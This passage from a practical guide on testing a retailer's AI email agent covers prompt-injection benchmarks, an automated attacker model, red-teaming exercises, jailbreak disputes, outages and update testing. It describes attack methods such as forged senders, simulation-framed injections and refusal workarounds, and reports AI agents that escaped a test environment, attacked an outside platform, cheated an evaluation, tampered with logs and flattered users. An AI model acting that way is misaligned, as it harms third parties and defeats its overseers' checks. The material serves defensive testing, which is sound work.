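The most robust model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. The figures for Terra and Luna, two less capable variants of GPT-5.6, were 30.4 and 43.9 percent. A retailer that chose Luna over Sol to save money would more than double an attacker's chances of success on this benchmark.

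The comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic published it about its own model, and it uses a fixed set of attacks, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security. The setup does not obviously favour Claude, though, because Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some.

The card therefore also reports adaptive attacks, in which a program had 200 attempts at each scenario. In 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54 percent of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All of these successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5 percent. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected around nine scenarios. In coding tasks the success rate was similar, at 0.56 percent, but the successes were spread over 13 of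 40 scenarios. A company could truthfully report that 0.56 percent of attempts on the coding tasks succeeded, or that attacks succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

These tests favoured the attacker, who could practise on the same scenarios used for scoring. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually do not know the system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying.

Rankings also depend on the task. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6 percent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. In a test of web browsing without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7 percent of the time against Mythos 5 and less than 1 percent against Sonnet 5. A retailer whose agent reads e-mail should look for the test closest to that task rather than assume that a more powerful model is harder to fool.

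These figures are not all comparable, so they don't show one steady decline. The 4.7 percent for Opus 4.5 and the 0.2 percent for Opus 5 come from different benchmarks, because Anthropic stopped using the older one after recent Claude models had nearly perfect scores on it. Changing the attacks can also make a newer model look worse. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted all adaptive attacks in Anthropic's computer-use test, and the company announced that it would develop stronger ones. Three months later, according to VentureBeat, attacks through a graphical interface succeeded against Opus 4.6 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attacks better. Comparisons within one system card are safer, and they do show progress. In the browsing test, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5 percent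 for Opus 4.8 to 3.7 percent for Opus 5.

Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported in its September *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). However, it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models tested, so resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to another. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, also has a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A deployer should read the prompt injection section of the card for the exact model it plans to rent.

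According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only how well the model resisted known attacks through connectors, the links to outside applications. OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better, but readers cannot convert that score into the chance that a persistent attacker gets through.

### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack

Writing good attacks by hand is slow, and AI companies need huge numbers of them to train resistant models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to train an automated attacker against its web browser's agent. In July 2026, OpenAI presented a much stronger successor in *GPT‑Red* (2026).

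GPT-Red learns by playing against other models. In each practice scenario, it controls one thing an outsider might control, such as the body of an e-mail, a banner on a web page or part of a file. It gets a reward if it causes a failure defined in the scenario's rules. The defending models get a reward if they resist and still finish their original task, so they cannot win by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest training runs of that kind, and uses GPT-Red only internally.

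GPT-Red was tested on a copy of an earlier public competition, with scenarios it had not trained on. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025, when people succeeded in all of a selected group of cases and an automated search succeeded in 69 percent. These results show that automated attackers have improved a great deal, but they do not prove that people are no longer needed, because the tests differ and OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side had.

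The case most like the retailer's involves an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

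An attacker who can practise on a copy may need only a few attempts on the real system, in which case blocking senders after ten suspicious e-mails would achieve little. An outsider would know less about the retailer's agent than GPT-Red knew about the vending machine, but could rent the same model, guess its instructions and practise for as long as they liked. But a fixed limit, such as the vending system's minimum price of 50 cents or the retailer's 200-euro cap, keeps each loss within a known size even when the attacker fully succeeds in manipulating the model.

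OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 percent of the time. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct attacks, in which the attacker addresses the model itself, Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

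Sol was trained against GPT-Red's methods and now fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which tests hidden instructions devised by people outside OpenAI, Sol failed within 15 attempts 20 percent of the time. The 20 percent figure is more relevant to a retailer that receives e-mail from strangers.

### Whether deployers still need their own tests

A sceptical manager could reasonably ask what testing by a shop with 40 employees can add when the provider has better attackers, far more computing power and people who work on this full time. In Anthropic's browsing test, with its strongest safeguards switched on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls this a big deal, given that OpenAI had said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

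The manager is partly right. The retailer has little reason to collect general jailbreaks and try them on a leading model, since the provider has done that more thoroughly. Choosing a robust model is also probably the cheapest improvement available. Luna and Opus 5 differ by a factor of about 20 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

The zero applies to Anthropic's own product, in which one safeguard inspects incoming material and another blocks dangerous actions, so the retailer cannot assume the same result. A firm that builds an agent on the bare model lacks these safeguards unless it adds similar ones, and without them attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even for the product, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the attack success rate by the rule of three, and only for similar scenarios and attacks.

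An average attack success rate also doesn't show where a model is weak. Jain and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about equally robust overall, with attacks succeeding 8.3 and 11.1 percent of the time. But in one scenario, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time on Opus and only 7 percent on GPT-5.4. That scenario accounted for about a third of all successful attacks on Opus. The ranking of the models changed so much between scenarios that a good overall rank did little to predict how robust a model would be in any particular one. The retailer can find out whether its refund process resembles a model's weak scenario only by testing that process.

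More fundamentally, the provider does not know what counts as an attack on this retailer. Its tests typically use instructions that clearly do not belong in the material, such as a command to forward private files. But nearly every e-mail from the retailer's customers contains instructions, and the agent is supposed to follow many of them. A model that resists every hidden command could still pay a thief who writes "Please refund the toaster to my new account", because an honest customer might send the same request, and the right response depends on the retailer's own rules about accounts and returns.

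The retailer's own tests can therefore be narrow and should focus on the few actions that cost money or expose data. They should cover every route by which a stranger's text reaches the agent and give the tester several rounds to read the reply and try again. If the agent can send money only to the original card and open only the sender's orders, many of these tests become simple checks that ordinary code enforces those two rules. Testing the remaining attacks, such as a false story about a broken dishwasher, requires someone who knows how the shop's customers write and what its employees would believe.

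## Red-teaming: people trying to break the system

Red-teamers look for failures that stored attacks miss. They usually produce a list of findings, with steps to reproduce each one, rather than a failure rate.

### How an exercise runs

The organisers first need a question whose answer will affect a decision. It has to be more specific than "Is the agent safe?" so that testers know where to begin. The retailer could ask whether a stranger with only an e-mail address can get money or another customer's data out of the agent, and its manager could decide beforehand to delay the launch if the answer is yes. The scope would then include the agent, its inbox, the order database and the refund function, but not the provider's servers, which the retailer has no right to attack.

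The next step is to write a threat model, which describes who might make the system fail, what they want, and what they know and can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each failure by the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. The retailer might choose three actors: a thief who wants refunds, a man who wants his former wife's new address, and a customer who doesn't realise that her dryer is dangerous.

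The team needs people who can play these parts. A security specialist knows how to forge an e-mail, an employee who has dealt with refund fraud knows which stories work, and a service technician knows which complaints point to a fire risk. A few real customers are useful because they write in ways the others wouldn't think of. The people who built the agent should be available to answer questions, but they tend to test the cases they had in mind when they built it. At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems, and each product's developers fix them.

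Testers who can read the agent's instructions and logs find more in two days than testers who see only its replies. A real thief would not have this access but might have months, so it makes sense to give the testers the instructions and note which findings depended on them.

The rules should be in writing and should give the testers permission, name someone who can stop the exercise at any time, and cover what to do if real customer data turns up. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers may see a lot of disturbing material, so they need to be able to stop and get support.

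The testers can use the same test copy as for the measured attacks, with a mail server that delivers nothing externally. In each session they pursue one goal for an hour or two and keep the exact text of every attempt, including failed ones. When an attempt works, they repeat it several times and count the successes.

Someone then has to decide which findings matter most. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could get hold of it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. The retailer could rate its own findings in a similar way, by how much money or data each one exposes, how many customers it affects, how much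 skill it takes to exploit, and how soon a stranger would come across it.

For each finding, the report gives the steps, the exact wording and the number of times the attack succeeded. It also lists the hours spent testing, the testers' skills and access, and the attacks that failed, because readers need these details to interpret a report of "no serious findings". After the repairs, the testers try the original attack and several variations, because a repair may stop only one wording or cause a new problem. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of this testing and repair. The retailer then adds the successful attacks to its regression tests.

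### Two days at the retailer

Suppose the retailer brings together a freelance security tester, its fraud specialist, a service technician and two customers, whom it pays with vouchers. On the first morning they read the agent's instructions and agree on the rules. They spend the afternoon trying to steal money and data. On the second morning they play honest customers with awkward problems, and in the afternoon they repeat whatever worked and rate it.

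The most serious finding concerns a protection that the retailer was proud of. The agent opens only orders that belong to the sender's e-mail address. But the mail server doesn't check for forgeries, so the security tester forges a customer's e-mail address and asks for replies at a different one. The agent looks up the customer's order and sends her home address to the tester. The attack works ten times out of ten, so the manager postpones the launch. A programmer turns on the server's forgery checks and makes the system send replies only to the e-mail address stored with the order. The tester spends another hour trying to get round these changes and fails.

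The technician then writes as a customer whose dryer "smells like warm dust" and has a hot plug. The agent suggests running one more cycle to see whether the smell goes away. It has instructions to pass on any mention of smoke, sparks or fire, and she has used none of those words. The agent fails to pass on 7 of 12 similar complaints. The retailer replaces the word list with a broader rule that sends every complaint about heat, smells, leaks or electric shocks to an employee. The manager considers the extra work worthwhile. The customers write 40 new complaints in their own words for the retest.

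The last finding is that the agent often refunds 15 euros for a scratched kettle without asking for a photograph, as it did in 6 of the fraud specialist's 10 attempts. The retailer's employees usually pay such claims too, because arguing costs more than the refund. The manager accepts the risk and records the decision, but has a programmer limit these payments to one per customer per year and 300 euros a month in total.

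### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

None of these invented findings needs a clever jailbreak, which fits Microsoft's experience. By October 2024, its AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from them:

1. Find out what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. Breaking an AI system doesn't take advanced mathematics.
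3. Red-teaming is different from running safety benchmarks.
4. Automation helps testers cover more of the risks.
5. Human judgement remains essential.
6. Harms such as bias are common but hard to measure.
7. Language models make old security risks worse and add new ones.
8. The work is never finished.

In one case behind the second lesson, a model that reads both text and images usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers asked in a text prompt, but often complied when they put the same kind of request on a picture. A retailer whose agent looks at photographs of dented dishwashers should therefore test it with a few photographs that have writing on them.

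The seventh lesson comes partly from a product that used AI to process videos. It contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component, and an attacker could reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The AI model played no part in this, so a team that tested only the model would have missed the problem, just as a team that only chatted with the retailer's agent would miss the forged sender. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

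To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex. They ran each prompt 50 times, since a single picture would have proved nothing, and labelled the pictures by hand. Red-teamers can use the same approach when one odd result makes them suspicious. If the agent gives a curt reply to a customer who writes poor German, for example, they can send the same complaint 50 times in good German and 50 times in poor German.

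Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain from it, since they do not expect any system to become unbreakable. By this standard, a trick that takes two days to develop is a minor problem if it yields one 200-euro refund, but a serious one if it works on every order. The retailer therefore also needs a daily limit on the total the agent can pay out.

These lessons are the considered opinion of a very experienced team, but they don't show how much red-teaming catches. Measuring that would require a count of the serious failures discovered later in products the team had tested, and the paper doesn't give one.

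### A competition with 272,000 attempts

A public competition brings in far more testers than any company employs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that Gray Swan held with 40,000 dollars in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios.

In each scenario, an agent worked on an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text it would read, such as an e-mail or a comment in a program. The attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give the user no hint that anything was wrong. In one example, a fake marketing e-mail gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail, so the summary looks normal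 and the user misses the deadline.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so the general patterns are now more useful than the ranking. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results.

For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. Attackers kept finding ways to succeed, but each success did not necessarily reveal a new weakness. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could score repeatedly with slightly different versions of one attack, and new scenarios opened partway through. Both could have prevented the slowdown expected if participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit.

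A few people had a disproportionate effect on the results. One participant wrote a template that presented the agent's task as a simulation, and 63 versions of it worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. A retailer that can afford only a few days of testing should therefore care more about who the testers are than how many there are.

The model testers practise on also matters. When the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 0 percent of the time on Opus 4.5. Testers who practise on a cheap, weak model may therefore learn nothing about the model the retailer uses.

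Dziemian and colleagues say their conditions favoured attackers more than real ones would. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a stranger would have to find this out or guess. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But the retailer's agent answers its e-mails, so a thief can read the reply and write again, which the competition did not allow within a conversation. The rates also average the attempts of experts and beginners, so a skilled thief might do considerably better.

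### What a clean result meant for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so the company added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Reports that people had got past the safeguards appeared within three days of the release.

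The reports are consistent with the bug bounty's result, because a jailbreak can work without being universal. Testers had found some jailbreaks before the launch. According to SC Media, the UK AI Security Institute got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a few hours. After about two days, it could make the model take several malicious steps in a row, but not complete a long attack. The institute described these results as interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models.

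After the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 had been "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers about explosives, chemistry and hacking. Anthropic says in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that the method wore down the model's own refusals but did not get past the separate classifiers. It also says that some of the answers came from other models and the rest contained only publicly available information.

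The most consequential report came from researchers at Amazon, and it led to a US government order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got the model to identify vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

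Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the researchers' paper, describes what they did in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. When Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned the results into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

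Neither account is disinterested. Anthropic was defending its product, and it had sent Moussouris the paper and asked for her opinion. The government called the report's source highly credible, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, said the severity was still disputed in late June. The two accounts do agree on the technical facts. The evidence suggests that testers got past the model's refusals and the outer edge of what the classifiers were meant to block, but that nobody publicly showed they had unlocked the abilities that made the model dangerous.

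Anthropic's repair, a newly trained classifier, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that any repair would make the model less useful to defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right.

Later tests also found many ordinary jailbreaks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks using 7,826 harmful requests and obtained 620 answers from Fable 5 that at least four of five grading models judged harmful. The model resisted attacks best where Anthropic had concentrated its protection. Attacks almost never succeeded on requests about ransomware or exploiting software flaws, but the model was weaker against requests for misinformation.

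A thousand hours is also very little compared with the time users may spend trying to break a model after launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentions hundreds of millions of users. If one in 10,000 of the first 100 million tried to break the model for an hour, they would put in 10,000 hours. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 1,000 clean hours give only about a 9 percent chance that the next 10,000 will be clean. The formula treats all hours alike, and bug-bounty hunters are more skilled than most users, so the real chance may be higher, though it would be unwise to count on that.

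How long testers take to break a system can be more informative than whether they break it. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers broke every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. For the retailer, "the security tester needed 11 hours to get a wrong refund" would be more useful than "the agent failed". If no tester succeeds, the report should include what the testers tried to do and how long they spent trying.

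### The charge that red-teaming is for show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared published red-teaming exercises and found that they differed in their purpose, what they tested, the conditions and how the results were used. A company could therefore announce that it had red-teamed a product without telling the public much. The researchers still considered red-teaming valuable, but not a cure for every risk.

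Practice has improved since then. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in response to such doubts, and their five-part description of a failure makes findings easier to compare. They admit that nobody has settled how far to standardise red-teaming, and warn that a single framework is often too restrictive. Dziemian and colleagues published the number of attempts as well as the successes, and released their test environment so that others can run their own attacks in it. They kept most of the successful attacks private, which reduces the risk of misuse but makes their results harder to check.

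People disagree about what counts as breaking a system. Pliny and Anthropic looked at the same screenshots and reached opposite conclusions. Results also depend on which model does the grading. Franco used five models to grade the same 6,840 answers from three Claude models. Four of them each rated between 58 and 67 percent of the answers harmful, while the fifth rated only 20 percent harmful. A company could make its product look safer by choosing the fifth grader, which would report about a third as many harmful answers as the others.

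The severity scales are meant to settle such arguments. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other tools. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same output today would score zero because every scanner can find the flaw. The principle is sensible, though it also supports Anthropic's view of the Amazon report. CNAS proposed a similar scale that also covers whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task, which is a useful addition.

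A small company can keep red-teaming from being just for show without waiting for a standard. The exercise has a purpose if the retailer's manager has decided in advance which findings would delay the launch, and has the authority to delay it. There is no point in paying for it if the launch date is fixed and nobody will act on the report.

### When the test itself does harm

Testers ask a system to misbehave, so they must make sure it can't do so outside the test. In an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to The Decoder, the models found a previously unknown software vulnerability, broke out of the test environment and then attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

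Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the behaviour of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces METR's findings, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them later joined the attack.

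If somebody copies the live settings into the test system, the retailer's refund agent could e-mail 300 real customers about refunds that don't exist. An accident like this is more likely than the agent hacking anyone, which is very unlikely. To prevent it, the test copy should have no passwords for the live mail server, database or payment service, and no internet connection except to the provider's model. Before the first session, somebody should try to send an e-mail and make a payment from inside the copy to confirm that neither gets out. The logs should be kept on a separate machine that the agent can't write to, and someone should watch them during the exercise and be able to shut the agent down.

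## After launch: outages, withdrawn models and updates

Tests before launch cover one version of the agent while everything it depends on is working. After launch, the provider's servers will sometimes fail, the provider may withdraw the model, and a new version will eventually replace the old one. The retailer therefore needs a fallback that takes over when the main system is unavailable or stopped, and a way to check whether an update has made the agent worse.

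### What can take over

| Fallback | What it can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a second provider | Nearly everything the agent does | Needs its own contract, instructions and tests |
| A smaller model on the retailer's own computer | Sort e-mails and answer simple questions, even if every provider is down | Makes more mistakes, and somebody has to maintain it |
| Fixed rules | Look up an order number and send the delivery status | Cannot understand a complaint |
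| A queue for employees | Everything, including odd cases | Slow, and a long outage swamps the staff |

The retailer can combine these. A second provider's model might do the agent's work, and if that fails too, fixed rules could send delivery updates while employees handle the rest. A weak fallback should also have fewer powers. A small local model that picks out urgent e-mails is useful even if it can't issue refunds.

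A program called a circuit breaker can switch to the fallback automatically. When the number of recent errors passes a set limit, it sends requests to the fallback instead of the model. After a few minutes it sends the model one test request, and it returns to normal if that succeeds.

The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. Suppose 2 percent of conversations normally run into a technical error, and the program stops the agent when 6 of the last 50 have had one. Chance alone would trigger a stop about once every four months. If a fault raised the error rate to 20 percent, the program would usually stop the agent within 30 conversations, or about four hours. Even a complete outage would take six conversations, or nearly an hour, to trigger a stop, so the program should also send the model a test message every minute.

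This kind of stop reacts only to errors that software can count, so it won't trigger if the agent is quoting the wrong returns period to everybody. A second stop could be based on money paid out, for example by suspending refunds once the day's total reaches twice the usual amount.

### How much a second provider helps

Availability, or uptime, is the share of time a service works. At 99.5 percent availability, the retailer is without the service for 0.5 percent of a 720-hour month, or 3.6 hours. If a second provider has the same availability and fails independently of the first, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the month, or about one minute.

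Some outages will affect more than one provider because they have a common cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two providers are unlikely to make the same configuration mistake on the same day, but they may rent computers in the same data centre. When one provider fails, its customers may also switch to the other and overload it.

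If a shared cause accounts for a tenth of each provider's downtime, both are down together for about 22 minutes a month. Other outages that overlap by chance add less than a minute. The second provider still removes about 90 percent of the downtime, but nearly all of the rest comes from shared causes. Voting among models similarly helps less when the models make the same mistakes.

The calculation also assumes an instant switch. If the main provider has six outages a month and each switch takes five minutes, the retailer loses another half hour.

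Published availability figures for AI services vary widely. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) report theirs on status pages, and Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives an earlier figure for Claude.

| Service | Period | Availability | Time lost per 30 days | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 6.8 hours | Uptime Institute |
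| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 6.0 hours | Anthropic |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 3.9 hours | Anthropic |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4 minutes | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 39 minutes | OpenAI |

The figures in the table cover different periods, and OpenAI averages over all models, subscription levels and types of error, so the failure of one model barely changes its figure. The table therefore does not prove that OpenAI's API is 50 times as dependable. OpenAI warns that individual customers may see different results. The retailer would do better to log its own failed requests for a few months.

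A second model from the same provider gives limited protection against outages, because both models can have problems at the same time. According to Anthropic's log, errors rose on 24 August for almost three hours on several Claude models at once, including the two most capable on general sale. A similar problem on 18 August at first appeared to affect at least five models.

Ordinary outages are a minor nuisance for a small retailer. At seven conversations an hour, 3.6 hours of downtime delays about 25 of the month's 5,000 conversations. That rises to about 60 if customers write only during a ten-hour day and every outage falls within it. Employees can handle that many, especially if an automatic reply tells customers to expect a delay. The main reason to pay for a second provider is the rare outage that lasts much longer.

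### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, which handles e-mail for many companies, failed in an incident that lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026). Microsoft (2026) lists its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, among the affected services, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, reports that ChatGPT and Claude had trouble connecting to Microsoft 365. For about a day, many of Claude's requests to customers' Microsoft mail and calendars returned errors.

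A backup model would not have solved this, because the fault was in the mail service. If the retailer's inbox had been on Exchange Online, a day's worth of customers could have been waiting for replies, whichever model it used. For such outages, the retailer needs another way for customers to get in touch, such as a telephone number or a web form that does not depend on the same mail service.

On the second day, the Claude API also had problems for about two and a half hours. Anthropic (2026) does not state the cause in its log, so the overlap may be a coincidence. Still, a company using both services in its support system would have had to diagnose two seemingly unrelated faults at once.

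Automatic switching between servers made a Microsoft 365 outage worse. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that an update in July had introduced a defect that could overwhelm servers under heavy load. Microsoft missed it because it tested mainly on weaker machines, where the problem was less severe. In November, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. When one server stopped responding, its traffic automatically moved to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. At the lowest point, reached within two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive.

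Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as they restarted. The retailer could have this problem on a smaller scale if, after a day without e-mail, its agent received 170 messages within minutes, along with second and third messages from customers tired of waiting. The agent should limit how fast it works through the backlog and group messages by order number, so that it pays only once when a customer has asked for the same 80 euros three times.

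### When a provider withdraws a model

The retailer could also lose its model while every server is working. On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it, because of the disputed report from Amazon's researchers. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched the model off for everyone. A European retailer would presumably have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check.

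The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The interruption lasted more than 18 days, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5 percent availability accumulates in ten years. Customers who rented the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too, and Anthropic restored its own services first.

Customers also got back a slightly different product. When the new, stricter classifier blocked a request, Anthropic sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. For the first week, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for it with extra credits.

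The damage was probably limited, because few companies could have built much on the model in three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers who were ready to switch to Opus 4.8 could carry on. A backup model from the same provider would have been enough in June, although it might have failed along with the first in August.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. If a later order covered several American providers, a European company would need a provider outside the United States or a model it had already downloaded. Either backup seems excessive for the retailer as long as some of its employees still know how to answer the e-mail, since employees answered all of it before the retailer had an agent.

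### Testing the fallback

A backup model needs its own tests because the retailer has tailored its instructions to the main model. For example, somebody may have added "Be generous with minor damage" because the main model turned down too many small claims. With the same instruction, a backup model that is already lenient may pay almost every claim. The backup may also fill in the refund function's fields differently, for example by writing "80,00" where the payment service requires "80.00".

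The retailer should test the backup on the same ordinary, difficult and adversarial cases as the main model. The adversarial cases matter because some models are far easier to fool than others. Status pages are public, so a thief can wait for the main provider to announce an outage and then attack the weaker backup. If the retailer can't test the backup thoroughly, it should let the backup answer questions but not issue refunds.

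A backup that passed its tests may not start months later if its access keys have expired, and an expired key is likely to go unnoticed on a service nobody uses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example alert that lists expired access keys among the reasons calls between services were failing.

The retailer should therefore practise switching to the backup. Once a quarter, on a quiet morning, somebody can cut the connection to the main model for an hour, time the switch and check whether employees know what to do. One conversation should be in the middle of a refund when the connection is cut, because a backup that has no record of a payment already sent may send it again. The exercise should end with a switch back to the main model, which can also go wrong.

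### Testing an update before it goes live

Many providers let a deployer pin the model version by requesting a particular dated version instead of the latest. This gives the retailer time to test a new version before adopting it. But providers eventually retire old versions, and the safeguards around a model can change while its name stays the same, as they did when Fable 5 returned.

Before adopting a new version, the retailer runs its stored regression tests on both versions and can then concentrate on the cases where the results differ. Suppose the new version fails nine cases that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2 percent of the time, so the new version is probably worse. Running those ten cases several more times shows which differences recur. A single failure can be enough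 to reject an update, for instance if the agent no longer passes on reports of a smoking dryer.

Next, the new version can run in shadow mode, working on copies of live conversations while the old one continues to answer customers. The new version's refunds go to a dummy function, so the retailer gets about 170 realistic comparisons a day at no risk to anyone. However, the retailer can't see how customers would have replied to the new version's messages.

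Large companies then usually give the new version to a small share of users, but this works less well for a small company. Five percent of the retailer's traffic is about eight conversations a day, so an agent that fails in 2 percent of conversations would produce about one failure every six days. Even if the retailer split its traffic evenly between the versions, it would need about two weeks for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the failure rate had doubled from 2 to 4 percent, and shadow mode is a better use of that time.

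Any trial covers only the conditions that occur while it is running. Microsoft's July update worked worldwide for more than three months before a particular combination of load and reduced capacity caused a failure. A version the retailer tries out in October may still fail in the week before Christmas.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after it passed most of the company's tests, but later withdrew it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

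OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial in separate tests. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

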